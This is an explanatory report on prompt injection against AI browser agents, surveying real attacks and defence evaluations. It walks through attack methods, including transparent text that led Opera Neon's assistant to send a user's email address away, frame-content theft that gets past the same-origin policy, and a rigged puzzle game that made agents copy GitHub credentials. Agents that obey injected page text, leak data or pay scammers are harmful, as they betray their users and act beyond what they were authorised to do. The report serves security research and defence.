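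To test the site, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. Four of the 26 models it tested paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler found no clear evidence that an agent had paid outside the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors.

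In a separate campaign, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank used structured data and hidden text to present itself as the official site. Zscaler gave the same 26 models the page's content and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when given only that page, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when given the page and other sources but not the official site. No model accepted the fake when also given the official site.

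## Tests of AI browsers in use

An AI browser is a web browser with a browser agent built in or added as an extension. Outside researchers have attacked several publicly available AI browsers and published the attacks that worked. Because they seldom publish failed attacks, their demonstrations show that a product was vulnerable to a particular attack at a particular time, but not how often it would fail. The companies that make the agents publish attack success rates from their own tests, and these rates depend on which attacks each company included.

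### Hidden text in Opera Neon

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Opera's AI browser would act on text its users could not see. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a web page containing fully transparent text. When a user asked the browser's assistant to summarise the page, the assistant processed all of the HTML, including the transparent text, which a screenshot would not have shown. It then opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address there and sent it to the attacker's server.

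Brave reported the flaw on 14 October 2025. Opera closed the report three days later as "Not Applicable", but on 20 October it told Brave it had done so by accident. Opera confirmed a fix the next day, and the attack no longer appeared to work when Brave retried it. Opera Neon was still in early access, so the general public could not yet use it.

The follow-up test covered only this flaw, so it does not show how Opera Neon would handle text hidden in other ways. Brave does not explain what Opera changed. Brave had earlier found a similar problem in Perplexity's browser, Comet. After a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit post, Brave was able to extract the user's email address from a Perplexity account page. An attacker may therefore not need their own website.

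### One site reading another's data

Both of Brave's attacks sent an outsider information from a site where the user was logged in. Browsers have a rule against this, the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, the combination of protocol, host name and port).

If a user is logged in to a bank in one tab and opens a malicious site in another, the malicious site's scripts cannot read the bank's page or the cookies that keep the user logged in. The site can try to embed the bank's page in a frame. Even if this works and the user sees both pages together, the browser still keeps the outer page from reading the inner one.

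A browser agent can get around this rule because it reads and types much as the user does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe how a malicious site could use one:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame with private content from another site.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Injected text on the page leads the agent to include the private content in its summary and to enter the summary in a form.
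4. The form sends the summary to the attacker.

The agent, rather than the attacker's page, reads the frame and copies its content to the attacker's page, as a user is also free to do. The same-origin policy therefore protects that content only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. Google gives a similar warning about unrestricted agents in its account of Chrome's security, and it limits which sites Chrome's agent may reach.

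The attack also requires that the private page allow other sites to embed it and that its cookies work inside a frame. Sites with sensitive data can block both. However, a malicious advertisement in a frame can also take content from the page around it. A ban on embedding the private page would not prevent this, because the private page is then the one the user opened.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who work at the University of Washington, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026.

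| Product | Finding |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in agent mode | The researchers completed the theft |
| Chrome with Gemini | Theft possible if an injection succeeds |
| Claude for Chrome | Theft possible if an injection succeeds |
| Perplexity Comet | Theft possible if an injection succeeds |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | More limited agent features, stronger security |

The study therefore shows one working theft and three products in which the browser would not prevent one. The researchers did not try to measure how often an injection would succeed against those three. They also found agents that could read passwords the browser masks on the screen, and products that met the conditions for forging a user's actions on other sites or planting false information in an agent's memory.

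The differences between products seem to come largely from how each one connects its agent to the browser. The researchers selected Claude as the model for Firefox AI Mode, which the university's news office calls the least risky product in the study. The researchers gave their strongest warning about Claude for Chrome, which also runs on Claude but, as an extension, can insert programs into web pages. Firefox passes its model limited information about a page in a fixed format, which protects users but also means the agent can do much less for them.

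All seven vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in detail. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, although the paper calls its Atlas demonstration a full proof of concept. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The study's website lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that never replied, but the first entry is probably a mistake for Perplexity.

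The study's page, last updated in April 2026, reports no fixes. The university said there was no clear way to solve the problem without limiting what the agents can do. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was in the safer group, partly funded the research. The test pages are public, so other researchers can check the results and repeat the tests on newer versions.

### A game that led to stolen credentials

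LayerX, a browser security company, used an interactive game instead of hidden text. It calls the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into obeying orders. Mascellino (2026) reported the work in June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

A user opens a page with a puzzle game and asks the agent to solve it. The game rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent has to accept its rules to make progress. Later, the game sends the agent to an address that appears to belong to the game but redirects to the user's work account on GitHub. The agent copies login credentials from the account and gives them to the attacker to win the game. LayerX used a harmless test file in place of real credentials.

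All six tools that LayerX tested completed the game and leaked the file, and none objected to the last step. The company reported the problem to each maker before publication.

| Tool | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Report closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
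| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

The reporting dates show that LayerX first broke most of these tools about eight months before the results appeared, so the six failures apply to the products as they were in late 2025 and early 2026. As of June 2026, OpenAI was the only maker with a working fix.

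LayerX says the game convinces an agent that it is in a fictional world where its safety rules do not apply. This may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. The user asked the agent to win, so copying the text may have looked like part of the task, much as the false login did in LoginTrap. The agent may also have failed to notice that the redirect had taken it out of the game and into a private account. LayerX does not report a run with the same last step but no game before it, the kind of comparison that Xu and colleagues made for their helpful websites.

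LayerX also does not state how many times it tried each tool, so six out of six means only that each product failed at least once. The result is still worrying, because the tools come from six different companies and the same idea worked on all of them.

An AI browser's success against some attacks is a poor guide to how it would handle a different one. Random identifiers protected ChatGPT Atlas from Choi and colleagues' false page data, but they do not stop attacks that use a game or ask the browser to copy text from a frame.

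### What the makers measure

In August 2025, Anthropic published results from a pilot of its Chrome extension in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. A separate set covered four types of attack specific to browsers, including form fields hidden in a page's code and text placed in a web address or a tab's title. On this set, new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

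These figures are out of date because Anthropic has since replaced both the model and the safeguards, but they still illustrate how to interpret an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic had designed the tested safeguards with such browser attacks in mind, so the zero shows that they stopped the attacks they were meant to stop. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that about one in nine attacks from the broader set still succeeded with the safeguards on.

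A test with a fixed list of attacks gets easier to pass as developers learn what is on it. Researchers therefore prefer adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. For a later version of the extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that it calls adaptive, which tries and combines many techniques known to be effective. The company tested the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. The attack success rate fell to about 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. This type of attacker searches known techniques thoroughly but could miss a new one, such as a rigged puzzle, if nobody had thought to include it.

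The models have since improved a great deal. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for a single attack attempt during computer use, in which an agent operates a whole desktop and not just a browser.

| Model | Extended thinking | Standard thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
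| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Giving a model more time to reason made little difference, while moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview cut the attack success rate about fortyfold. The rate also depended on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. Publishing only the coding result could have made the model look immune.

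*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports an attack success rate of 0.68%, or 1 in 148, against Mythos Preview in browser tests without safeguards. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did slightly better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Anthropic says more modestly that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use.

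No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.9% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The interval for Mythos Preview is about 0.1% to 3.7%, so the results do not show that Opus 5 is safer. If attacks worked in one scenario in a thousand, a test with 129 scenarios would find no successes 88% of the time. These calculations treat the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that users will face, but Anthropic chose them.

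OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caution concerns tests of the model's own goals and conduct, but it also applies here.

In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gave attackers 15 attempts, Opus 5 did not reach zero. The Decoder gives these success rates:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
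|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The July figures do not describe Anthropic's current best model, because Anthropic has released newer models since then. It published a system card with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in that card.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published in October from a test that was not specific to browsers. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the person typing tries to override the developer's rules, but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Direct attacks therefore succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks 2.87%, which made indirect attacks almost 300 times as likely to succeed.

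One published result for Google's Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor that tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model withstood the other tests tried on it, but one success is enough to show that it is not immune. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the benchmark to produce high success rates. Its commercial incentive is the opposite of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but neither incentive makes the results wrong.

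The three companies' results do not support a ranking because the tests used different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, and only some involved a browser. The attack rates also do not show how many ordinary tasks each agent completed under the same settings.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises quickly with *k* even when *p* is low.

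In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on an injection benchmark called ART, a single attempt succeeded in 0.6% of cases, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 4.8%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45%.

VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 in computer use also fall short of the formula, though from a much higher starting point.

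| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, ART | 0.6% | 100 | 45% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Against Opus 4.6, the attacker's measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the breaches by a persistent attacker. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

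Attempts are independent if the result of one gives no information about the next. That is unlikely here, since some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, every attack might fail in 95 of 100 scenarios, while each attempt in the other five has a 12% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would then be 0.6%, the same as for Mythos Preview. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in those five scenarios and no others, which is 5% of the total. This example is invented, but its 5% is close to the measured 4.8%. If the real pattern is similar, most users of such a model would be safe even from a persistent attacker, but almost anyone who kept trying could succeed on a few tasks.

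An attacker's later attempts can also be more likely to succeed than the first, as with MUZZLE. A formula that assumes the attempts are independent and uses the first attempt's success rate would then underestimate the risk.

For the same reasons, nobody can derive a reliable success rate for a single attempt from Gray Swan's 2.0% after 15 attempts. Using that 2.0% in the formula as the chance of success per attempt would also be a mistake, because it already accounts for all 15 attempts.

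An attacker can also repeat an attack by putting the text on a public web page, where many users' agents each read it once. The expected number of successes is the number of visits multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the visits are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, which a test with 129 scenarios would usually miss, a million visits would lead to an average of 1,000 successes.

Those successes would probably be spread unevenly over attacks, because agents that run on the same model tend to react similarly to the same text. Most injected texts may fail almost everywhere, while a few work on a large share of the agents that read them. MUZZLE's proven attacks, for example, usually worked again when Syros and colleagues reran them. The damage from such a text depends largely on how quickly the browser's maker responds. Opera had a fix within a week of Brave's report, whereas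 LayerX's attack still worked on Claude's extension after an attempted fix.

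## Tests of defences that filter the page or train the model

A developer can try to stop an injection before the agent acts on it by changing what the model reads or how it responds. Four such approaches rely on different assumptions.

| Approach | What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden content | Deletes text that a person would not see | The attack is hidden, and the agent can work without the deleted text |
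| Filtering | Has another model look for suspicious passages, then deletes them or blocks the page | An injection looks different from ordinary page text |
| Reminders | Adds text that tells the model to follow only the user | The model can tell when a page's request conflicts with the user's task |
| Training | Trains the model on examples so that it ignores instructions in data | The software can mark which text is data, and later attacks resemble the examples |

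A staged injection strains all of these assumptions, because each page may contain only a direction that would be unremarkable by itself.

### Removing text that people cannot see

Many websites contain hidden text for good reasons. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) mentions text for screen readers and form fields that carry security codes. Accessibility labels are particularly hard to do without, because an agent that reads the accessibility tree, like those in *SPIDES* (2026) and *Prismata* (2026), needs a button's name to choose it, even though the software uses an identifier to click it. If the software deleted every name, the model would get only a list of numbered buttons.

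Deleting only the attributes that contain labels would do less damage. A button with visible text would still have a name, because the browser falls back on that text. In the earlier kettle example, the deletion would correct the button's name from "Save for later" to "Add to basket". But a button that shows only a magnifying glass or a shopping basket would lose its name, and an agent without a screenshot could not tell what it was for. Deleting only long labels would remove most full instructions, but a two-word label can still mislead an agent.

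Removing hidden text also does not stop a staged injection in visible posts. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes a stricter defence, in which software replaces all untrusted content, such as comments, reviews and advertisements, with labelled placeholders. The software does not need to recognise an attack, so it would block even the harmless-looking parts of a staged injection, provided it correctly identifies which parts of the page outsiders wrote. Masking would not help against a site's own operator, as in GapLeak, and an agent that has to compare reviews would still need some way to read them.

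### Reminders and filters against a staged injection

Liu and colleagues tested five defences against WebTrap, their attack that splits an instruction across three pages. Three were reminders. The researchers put one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), repeated another with every message, and added a third after each page to state that only the user's task was trustworthy. The other two were filters that split a page into passages and deleted any that a language model flagged. One filter searched every page, and the other only pages that had failed a check that needed less computation. The table gives the results for long GitLab tasks, with 24 runs per row.

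| Defence | Took a step towards the attacker goal | Attacker goal completed | User task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | 66.67% | 75.00% |
| Reminder in the system prompt | 91.67% | 29.17% | 58.33% |
| Reminder with every message | 91.67% | 12.50% | 58.33% |
| Reminder after each page | 100.00% | 12.50% | 50.00% |
| Filter on pages that failed the check | 58.33% | 4.17% | 50.00% |
| Filter on every page | 37.50% | 4.17% | 58.33% |

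With reminders, the agent still took a step towards the attacker's goal in over 90% of runs, but usually did not complete it. A language model judged which steps counted and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 200 steps. It does not seem to have been oversensitive, since it found such a step in only 2 of 24 runs under one of the single-page attacks. WebTrap's first page only gives directions, and a model working hard to complete the user's task has no obvious reason to reject directions that seem to help. The conflict with the user's wishes becomes clear only when a later page contains instructions to do something the user would not want.

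With the filters in place, the attack succeeded in one run of 24, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The filters did not have to recognise all three pages, because removing only the last page's text had already cut the successes from 16 runs to 3. That page openly requests the attacker's goal, so it is probably the easiest for a filter to catch. Both filters examine one page at a time, and WebTrap does not show how they would handle a sequence in which every page looks harmless.

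Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking WebTrap makes the agent less useful, but the website results are weak evidence for this. The agent finished the user's task in 12 to 14 runs with a defence and in 18 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these runs included the attack, so the detour, rather than the defence, may have caused some of the unfinished tasks.

The file-system test is more convincing. Without a defence, the agent finished 8 of 20 user tasks under WebTrap. With either filter, it completed neither the attacker's goal nor the user's task in any run, because the filters had also deleted the file and folder information it needed to navigate. With the system-prompt reminder, the agent finished more user tasks (13 instead of 8), but it also took a step towards the attacker's goal in more runs (19 instead of 8).

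All five defences work without retraining the model, and the researchers tested them on only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The attacks were not adaptive, because the attacker did not know which defence was in use, although Liu and colleagues had written WebTrap's texts to withstand reminders.

### BrowseSafe

BrowseSafe is a filter from researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity. It checks outside content each time the agent receives some:

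1. The developer marks every tool that can return outside content, such as those that read web pages or emails.
2. When the agent uses one of these tools, BrowseSafe takes the raw content and ignores any AI-written summary, which an injection could already have influenced.
3. It divides long content into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent plans its next step.
4. If it flags any chunk, it replaces the whole result with a notice that it has blocked the content. The notice leaves out the suspicious text, so that the agent cannot fall for it while trying to explain the danger.

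In a test on 3,680 pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the pages with injections, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.904 out of 1. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 and took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one second.

On the public web, far fewer than 97.8% of BrowseSafe's alarms would be correct, because injections are much rarer there than in the test. The published figures imply that BrowseSafe flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injected pages per million in their web survey. At these rates, a filter would correctly flag about seven pages in every million and wrongly flag about 17,000. Zhang and colleagues filled the test pages with harmless text that resembled attacks, so ordinary pages may be easier to classify,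 but most alarms would almost certainly still be false.

The harmless look-alikes lowered average accuracy across more than 20 models from 90.2% on pages with none to 81.2% on pages with three (guessing would give 50%). Detectors trained without look-alikes tended to memorise words common in attacks.

Models detected injections more easily in hidden parts of a page than in rewritten visible paragraphs, which is encouraging for defences against metadata attacks. However, BrowseSafe's F1 score fell to 0.788 when the test used hiding places absent from its training. A filter that was not trained on injections in accessibility attributes may therefore miss them.

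Accuracy also depended on the injection's wording, averaging 84.9% for open commands and 74.6% for text written to blend in with the page. The separate parts of a staged injection could be even harder to detect, because BrowseSafe classifies each tool result by itself and keeps no record of how earlier pages fit together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if a borderline page gets through, a separate check on the agent's later actions could become stricter.

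### Injections that a real agent encountered

The attacks in the original BrowseSafe test were artificial. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, built mostly from injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Each of its 38,675 pairs contains a page with an injection and the same page without it. The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of these pairs and compared it with general-purpose models on the rest.

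| Detector | F1 score, HTML | F1 score, accessibility tree | Harmless pages flagged, HTML | Harmless pages flagged, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 | 0.930 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 0.916 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 0.844 | 4.0% | 4.8% |

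Detectors often caught an attack in one page representation and missed it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, found 73.7% of the injections using its best single representation. It found 87.7% when an alarm in any of three text representations counted as a detection, though this would also add false alarms.

The accessibility-tree scores provide little evidence about injections in accessibility labels, because only 27 of the 9,175 attacked pages in the test set had the injection in alt text or an ARIA attribute such as aria-label. The test also provides little evidence about staged injections, since the researchers classed only 11 of the injections as spread across pages.

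Chen and colleagues also had 15 models carry out the user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. "Following" here includes partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection requested, so these figures are not attack success rates. The results suggest that a separate check for attacks can be useful even if the same model runs the agent.

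The benefit was much smaller once the attacker could adapt. The researchers ran each of 1,024 tasks on an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard protecting it.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
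| User task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but a persistent attacker usually found a version that worked. It also lowered the agent's task completion on harmless pages by almost seven percentage points. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that aimed to change something, such as the contents of an account, the protected agent also completed the user's task, so the result would not have revealed the attack, as with WebTrap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness across a wider range of defences, with adaptive attacks succeeding in about 92% of cases on average.

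### Detectors that read a model's activations

Another kind of detector uses the activations of the agent's model, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. A simple classifier can learn to distinguish the activations for clean pages from those for pages with injections. In principle, the software could then stop the agent before it chose an action.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (June 2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, using recordings of 80 web tasks. They placed injections in a visible banner on the screenshot, in the accessibility tree, and in the output of a tool. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen injected step higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

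The detector scored 0.998 on banners but 0.705 on injections in the accessibility tree. To catch 95% of the tree injections, it would have had to flag about 75% of clean steps. The researchers then replaced the malicious text with other text to check what the detector was responding to.

| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malicious banner and clean pages | 0.998 |
| Banner of scrambled characters and clean pages | 0.998 |
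| Malicious banner and scrambled banner | 0.489 |
| Malicious banner and banner with a harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Malicious text in the accessibility tree and clean pages | 0.705 |
| Malicious and harmless text in the accessibility tree | 0.355 |

The detector scored meaningless banners as highly as malicious ones, so its near-perfect result came largely from detecting that a banner was present. It could partly separate malicious banners from harmless instructions, so it may also have responded somewhat to meaning. In the accessibility tree, it tended to score harmless additions as more suspicious than malicious ones.

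Li and colleagues found an even simpler shortcut for the text injections. A classifier that used only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000. Every injection made the input longer, so the classifier could tell injected inputs from clean ones without any information about their content. A real agent has no clean version of the page for comparison, so it could not use this shortcut.

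BrowseSafe++ avoids some of these problems by pairing pages that differ only in the injection. But to protect privacy, its makers had a language model rewrite the rest of each page while leaving the injection unchanged, so a detector trained on these pages could do well partly by noticing a passage with a different author. Adding harmless text by another author to the clean pages would test whether detectors do this.

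The June study covers one model and only 20 test tasks, so it cannot show that activation-based detectors fail in general. It also leaves open whether they could catch a staged injection, because Li and colleagues put an injection in only one step of each task and measured whether an injection was present, not whether the agent followed it. A detector might pick up influence that builds up over several pages, since a model's activations depend on its whole input, including the history of earlier steps.

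### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Training is meant to fix the underlying weakness, the missing boundary between instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the two in separate channels. The software places special markers between the developer's instruction and the outside data, and removes any imitation of those markers from the data. The researchers then trained models on examples with extra instructions in the data, so that the models learned to follow only the developer's instruction.

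StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2%. It was less effective against automated searches for attack text. On a Llama model, it cut one search's success rate from 97% to 9%, but another's only from 97% to 58%.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the training objective. For an input *x* that contains an injection, let *y*₁ be the answer to the real instruction and *y*₂ the answer to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*), which makes *y*₁ more likely but never shows the model *y*₂. Because a language model has a vast number of possible answers, *y*₂ can remain likely too. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both answers, teaching it to prefer *y*₁. After this training, handwritten attacks failed every time, and the success rates of automated searches were mostly below 10%.

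Later attacks designed around the models' internal architecture broke defences of this kind, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025).

The original tests also used a simpler setting than web browsing, with one instruction and one passage of data. A browser agent's input includes many pages and the agent's own earlier replies. If the first page of a staged injection persuades the agent to take a detour, the agent may write the detour into its plan. Because the model wrote the plan itself, training it to distrust outside data may not stop it from following the detour. Liu and colleagues mention StruQ and SecAlign but did not test either against WebTrap, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

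The makers of commercial agents instead train their models on simulated browsing. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. It also scans outside content with classifiers. Its published results suggest that training alone is not enough, since attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 by itself and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards.

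OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a browser agent against an automated attacker. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained to find injections that work on the agent. A simulator shows the attacker how the agent reasoned and acted. When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI can see the agent's full reasoning and outsiders cannot, which should help OpenAI find attacks before they do. In one attack found this way, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

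This kind of training could prepare an agent for staged injections, because the attacker learns from the outcome of a whole task. OpenAI reports attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. But a long series of harmful actions can start from a single text, as it did with the resignation email, and OpenAI does not report training against instructions split across several pages. It also does not give success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

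## Tests of defences that check actions before they happen

Filters and training are meant to stop a page from misleading the agent. Other defences check the agent's actions before they happen, in case a page has already misled it. They allow a consequential action, such as a payment, a deletion or a grant of access, only if it falls within what the user has authorised, whatever the agent has read.

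Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, explains the problem using the classic example of a confused deputy. A compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and its users could name the output file. If a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The authority to write came from one party and the choice of file from another, and the compiler never checked whether that authority was meant to be used for that choice. With a browser agent, the user's login supplies the authority, and a web page can supply the choice of button, payee or address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, and examines what authority text from outside sources can cause an agent to use.

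The usual way to limit that authority is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent ordering a bow tie does not need to reset the user's password. The difficulty is working out what each task requires without trusting the page.

### Three checks on a sensitive action

Xu and colleagues designed action-authorization separation to stop Earn-then-Exploit, their attack in which a website gives correct help before it makes an improper request. A company lists the operations it considers sensitive and draws up a table of who may perform each one. Before the agent performs a listed operation, it has to check three things:

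1. **Source.** The action comes from the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation.
2. **Necessity.** No safe route reaches the user's goal without the action.
3. **Authorisation.** The table allows whoever originated the request to perform the operation. The table forbids anything it does not list.

If any check fails, the agent refuses the action. It then takes the safe route if there is one, and otherwise reports that it cannot finish the task.

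In the paper's worked example, an agent connects an order system to a message service with a connector from an outside marketplace. The connector delivers all the order events. The marketplace then presents a package of rules as mandatory, and an unprotected agent loads it. The request to load it fails all three checks because it comes from the marketplace, the task is already complete without the package, and the table doesn't allow an outside marketplace to load rules. A check of the package's authenticity would find nothing wrong, because the package is exactly what the marketplace advertised.

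The researchers tested this defence and four others on two coding agents in the same 56 simulated workplaces as the attack.

| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Task completion, ZCode | Task completion, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Lower priority for outside content | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Identifiers must match a trusted register | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
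| Labels in the style of CaMeL | 14.3% | 0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Separate channels in the style of StruQ | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Action-authorization separation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A result of zero across 56 workplaces is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test's design is a bigger reason for doubt than its sample size.

Action-authorization separation ran as text in the system prompt, with no separate software to enforce it. The model that had just read the misleading pages also carried out the checks, including whether an action was necessary, which the attacker had lied about. The people who designed the harmful actions also supplied the prompt's list of sensitive operations and its permission table. A real company would have to write its table without knowing what an attacker would try.

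Every workplace also had a safe route to the user's goal, so an agent that refused all sensitive operations could have achieved the same perfect scores. Xu and colleagues report no test in which the user had authorised a sensitive action, and their rule might block such an action. If a user endorses a website's suggestion, the action passes the source check, but the rule still checks the website's rights in the table, and the website has none by default.

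The four comparison defences were also prompts. The real StruQ trains the model, and the real CaMeL surrounds it with software, so the table is weak evidence of how either would have performed. The researchers do not report an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knew the three checks would try to write a final page that appeared to pass them.

### The same policy as an instruction and as a gate

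Hossen's experiment, published in October 2026, shows that a check's effectiveness can depend heavily on where it runs. Browser Use agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 received ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page about a billing system. A note on the page led them to approve another company's access to the user's account, or to register an outside address that would receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs. When the page carried a harmless note instead, no agent attempted the action in 92 runs.

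Hossen then set a policy that only the user's task can authorise such an action, and applied it in two ways, as an instruction in the agent's prompt and as a gate in the service that receives the request. Before the agent opens any page, the gate records the exact company and account, or the exact web address, that the task authorises. It rejects every request that does not match.

| Defence | Unauthorised actions completed | Authorised actions completed |
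|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Instruction (Claude Haiku 4.5, account access only) | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gate | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The gate did not make the agents harder to mislead. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected it each time.

The instruction had worked much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages marked the note as untrusted in their code and used the same terms as the instruction, which probably helped the model recognise the problem. A real attacker would not include these clues. Tests of other prompt-based defences, including action-authorization separation, could also overstate protection if their pages contain similar clues.

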